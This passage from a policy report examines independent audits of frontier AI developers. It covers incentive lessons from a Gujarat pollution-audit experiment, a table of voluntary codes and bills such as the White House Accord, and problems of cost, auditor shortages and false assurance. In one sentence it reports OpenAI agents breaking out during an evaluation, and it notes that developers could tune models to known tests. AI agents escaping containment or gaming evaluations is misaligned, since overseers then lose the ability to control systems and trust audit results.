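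Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply in other industries, and some claims about AI are harder to check than emissions. An engineer can remeasure a factory's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. An AI auditor can rerun a benchmark, but no instrument measures whether a model is below Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. Two honest experts might disagree about that, so paying auditors for accuracy would partly reward them for guessing what the expert checking their work would say.

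The AI industry is also much smaller than the one in the experiment, which had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories. There are only a few frontier developers, and perhaps two or three organizations are qualified to audit a claim about biological weapons. Random assignment does little when so few auditors are available, because the same auditor is likely to get the same client again.

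Honest audits also led to less pollution because the regulator could act on them by closing a factory or cutting off its electricity. It reserved the harshest penalties for the worst polluters. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad report might not change anything. The regulator was also a willing partner, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that it approved the reforms under study and was part of the study team. An AI developer may have no regulator with that much authority or interest.

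AI evaluators face pressure from more than fees. METR also worried about future invitations, and a rule letting an outside body assign the investigators would have removed that worry, but paying METR from a central fund would not have. The repeat checks may be the easiest part to copy, because even in a small field a second team could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests without telling the auditor in advance which ones.

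### Laws, bills and the White House Accord

Governments have begun to include outside checks in AI rules, but most of the rules below are voluntary or were only proposals in the versions described.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Outside check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that sign it | Independent evaluation, including after release | Voluntary, but signing helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act |
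| FRONTIER Act (United States) | Frontier AI companies | Audits | Bill introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | An external auditor | None |
| California's SB 813, early 2025 version | Developers that want certification | Certification by private bodies approved by the state | Bill |
| California's AB 1405, 2025 version | AI auditors | Registration of auditors with the state | Bill |

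The EU Code gives developers the clearest duty, but Brundage and colleagues note that it applies only when a developer can find qualified evaluators. There are so few that a developer could often use this exception honestly. Developers also look for the evaluators themselves, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. They report their results to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the Code.

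Goyal and colleagues cite the FRONTIER Act, whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation", as a proposal to require audits of frontier companies. It is a bill, so it imposes no obligations. If Congress takes it up, the Gujarat experiment suggests looking first at who would choose the auditors and whether anyone would repeat their work.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that hired a lenient auditor could truthfully say it had been audited.

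State measures include Illinois's SB 315 and two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The early version of SB 813 would have let developers use a model's certification as a defense in some lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405 would instead have regulated auditors, requiring them to register with the state and giving people a way to report their misconduct. That could help outsiders identify bad auditors, but it would not make developers hire good ones.

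California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger this duty, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, as involving deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation when they broke out.

### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

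Audit fees are small for the largest developers. Even an audit costing several million dollars a year would equal only an hour or two of Anthropic's revenue. Senior staff's time and any delay to a release could cost far more. Fees would also burden small companies, and some might decide not to launch a product. Brundage and colleagues would reserve the most expensive audits for the greatest risks. They also point out that if audits are optional, careful developers pay for them while their competitors don't, which is an argument for requiring them.

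A shortage of auditors is harder to solve with money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research has 15 to 20, and the UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Accounting and security firms could supply more people, with AI specialists working under them, and universities have many researchers with the right technical skills, but training them takes time. A law requiring AAL-2 audits of every developer next year would probably lead to many poor audits.

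Auditors may also avoid the cases where they are most needed. A small nonprofit that audits a very dangerous model could be sued for far more than its fee, either by victims if it misses a problem or by the developer if it reports one. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. That protection would have to be narrow, because broad protection could leave victims of an accident with nobody to sue.

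Developers also worry about leaks, but companies in other industries have ways of preventing them. Before a merger, for example, a small team can examine a rival's secrets in a closed room if it takes no part in decisions where those secrets would matter. AI auditors could similarly work on the developer's premises, using computers the developer monitors. But the developer could then also see the tests and prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

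The most serious objection is that audits could become a formality and lead people to trust claims they should doubt. An auditor approved Enron's accounts, and investors often believe an audit rules out fraud, though auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and follow up anything suspicious, instead of working through a fixed list. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modeled on the one the United States set up for accountants after Enron. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in accounting since then.

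They also propose that each report state its assurance level and the system version it covers, and that the approval lapse when the system changes in an important way. This would make it harder for a developer to advertise an old AAL-1 audit as proof that its latest model is safe. In Gujarat, the regulator knew that the old audits were unreliable and mostly ignored them. Customers and investors who read that an AI developer has passed an audit may not know enough to do the same.
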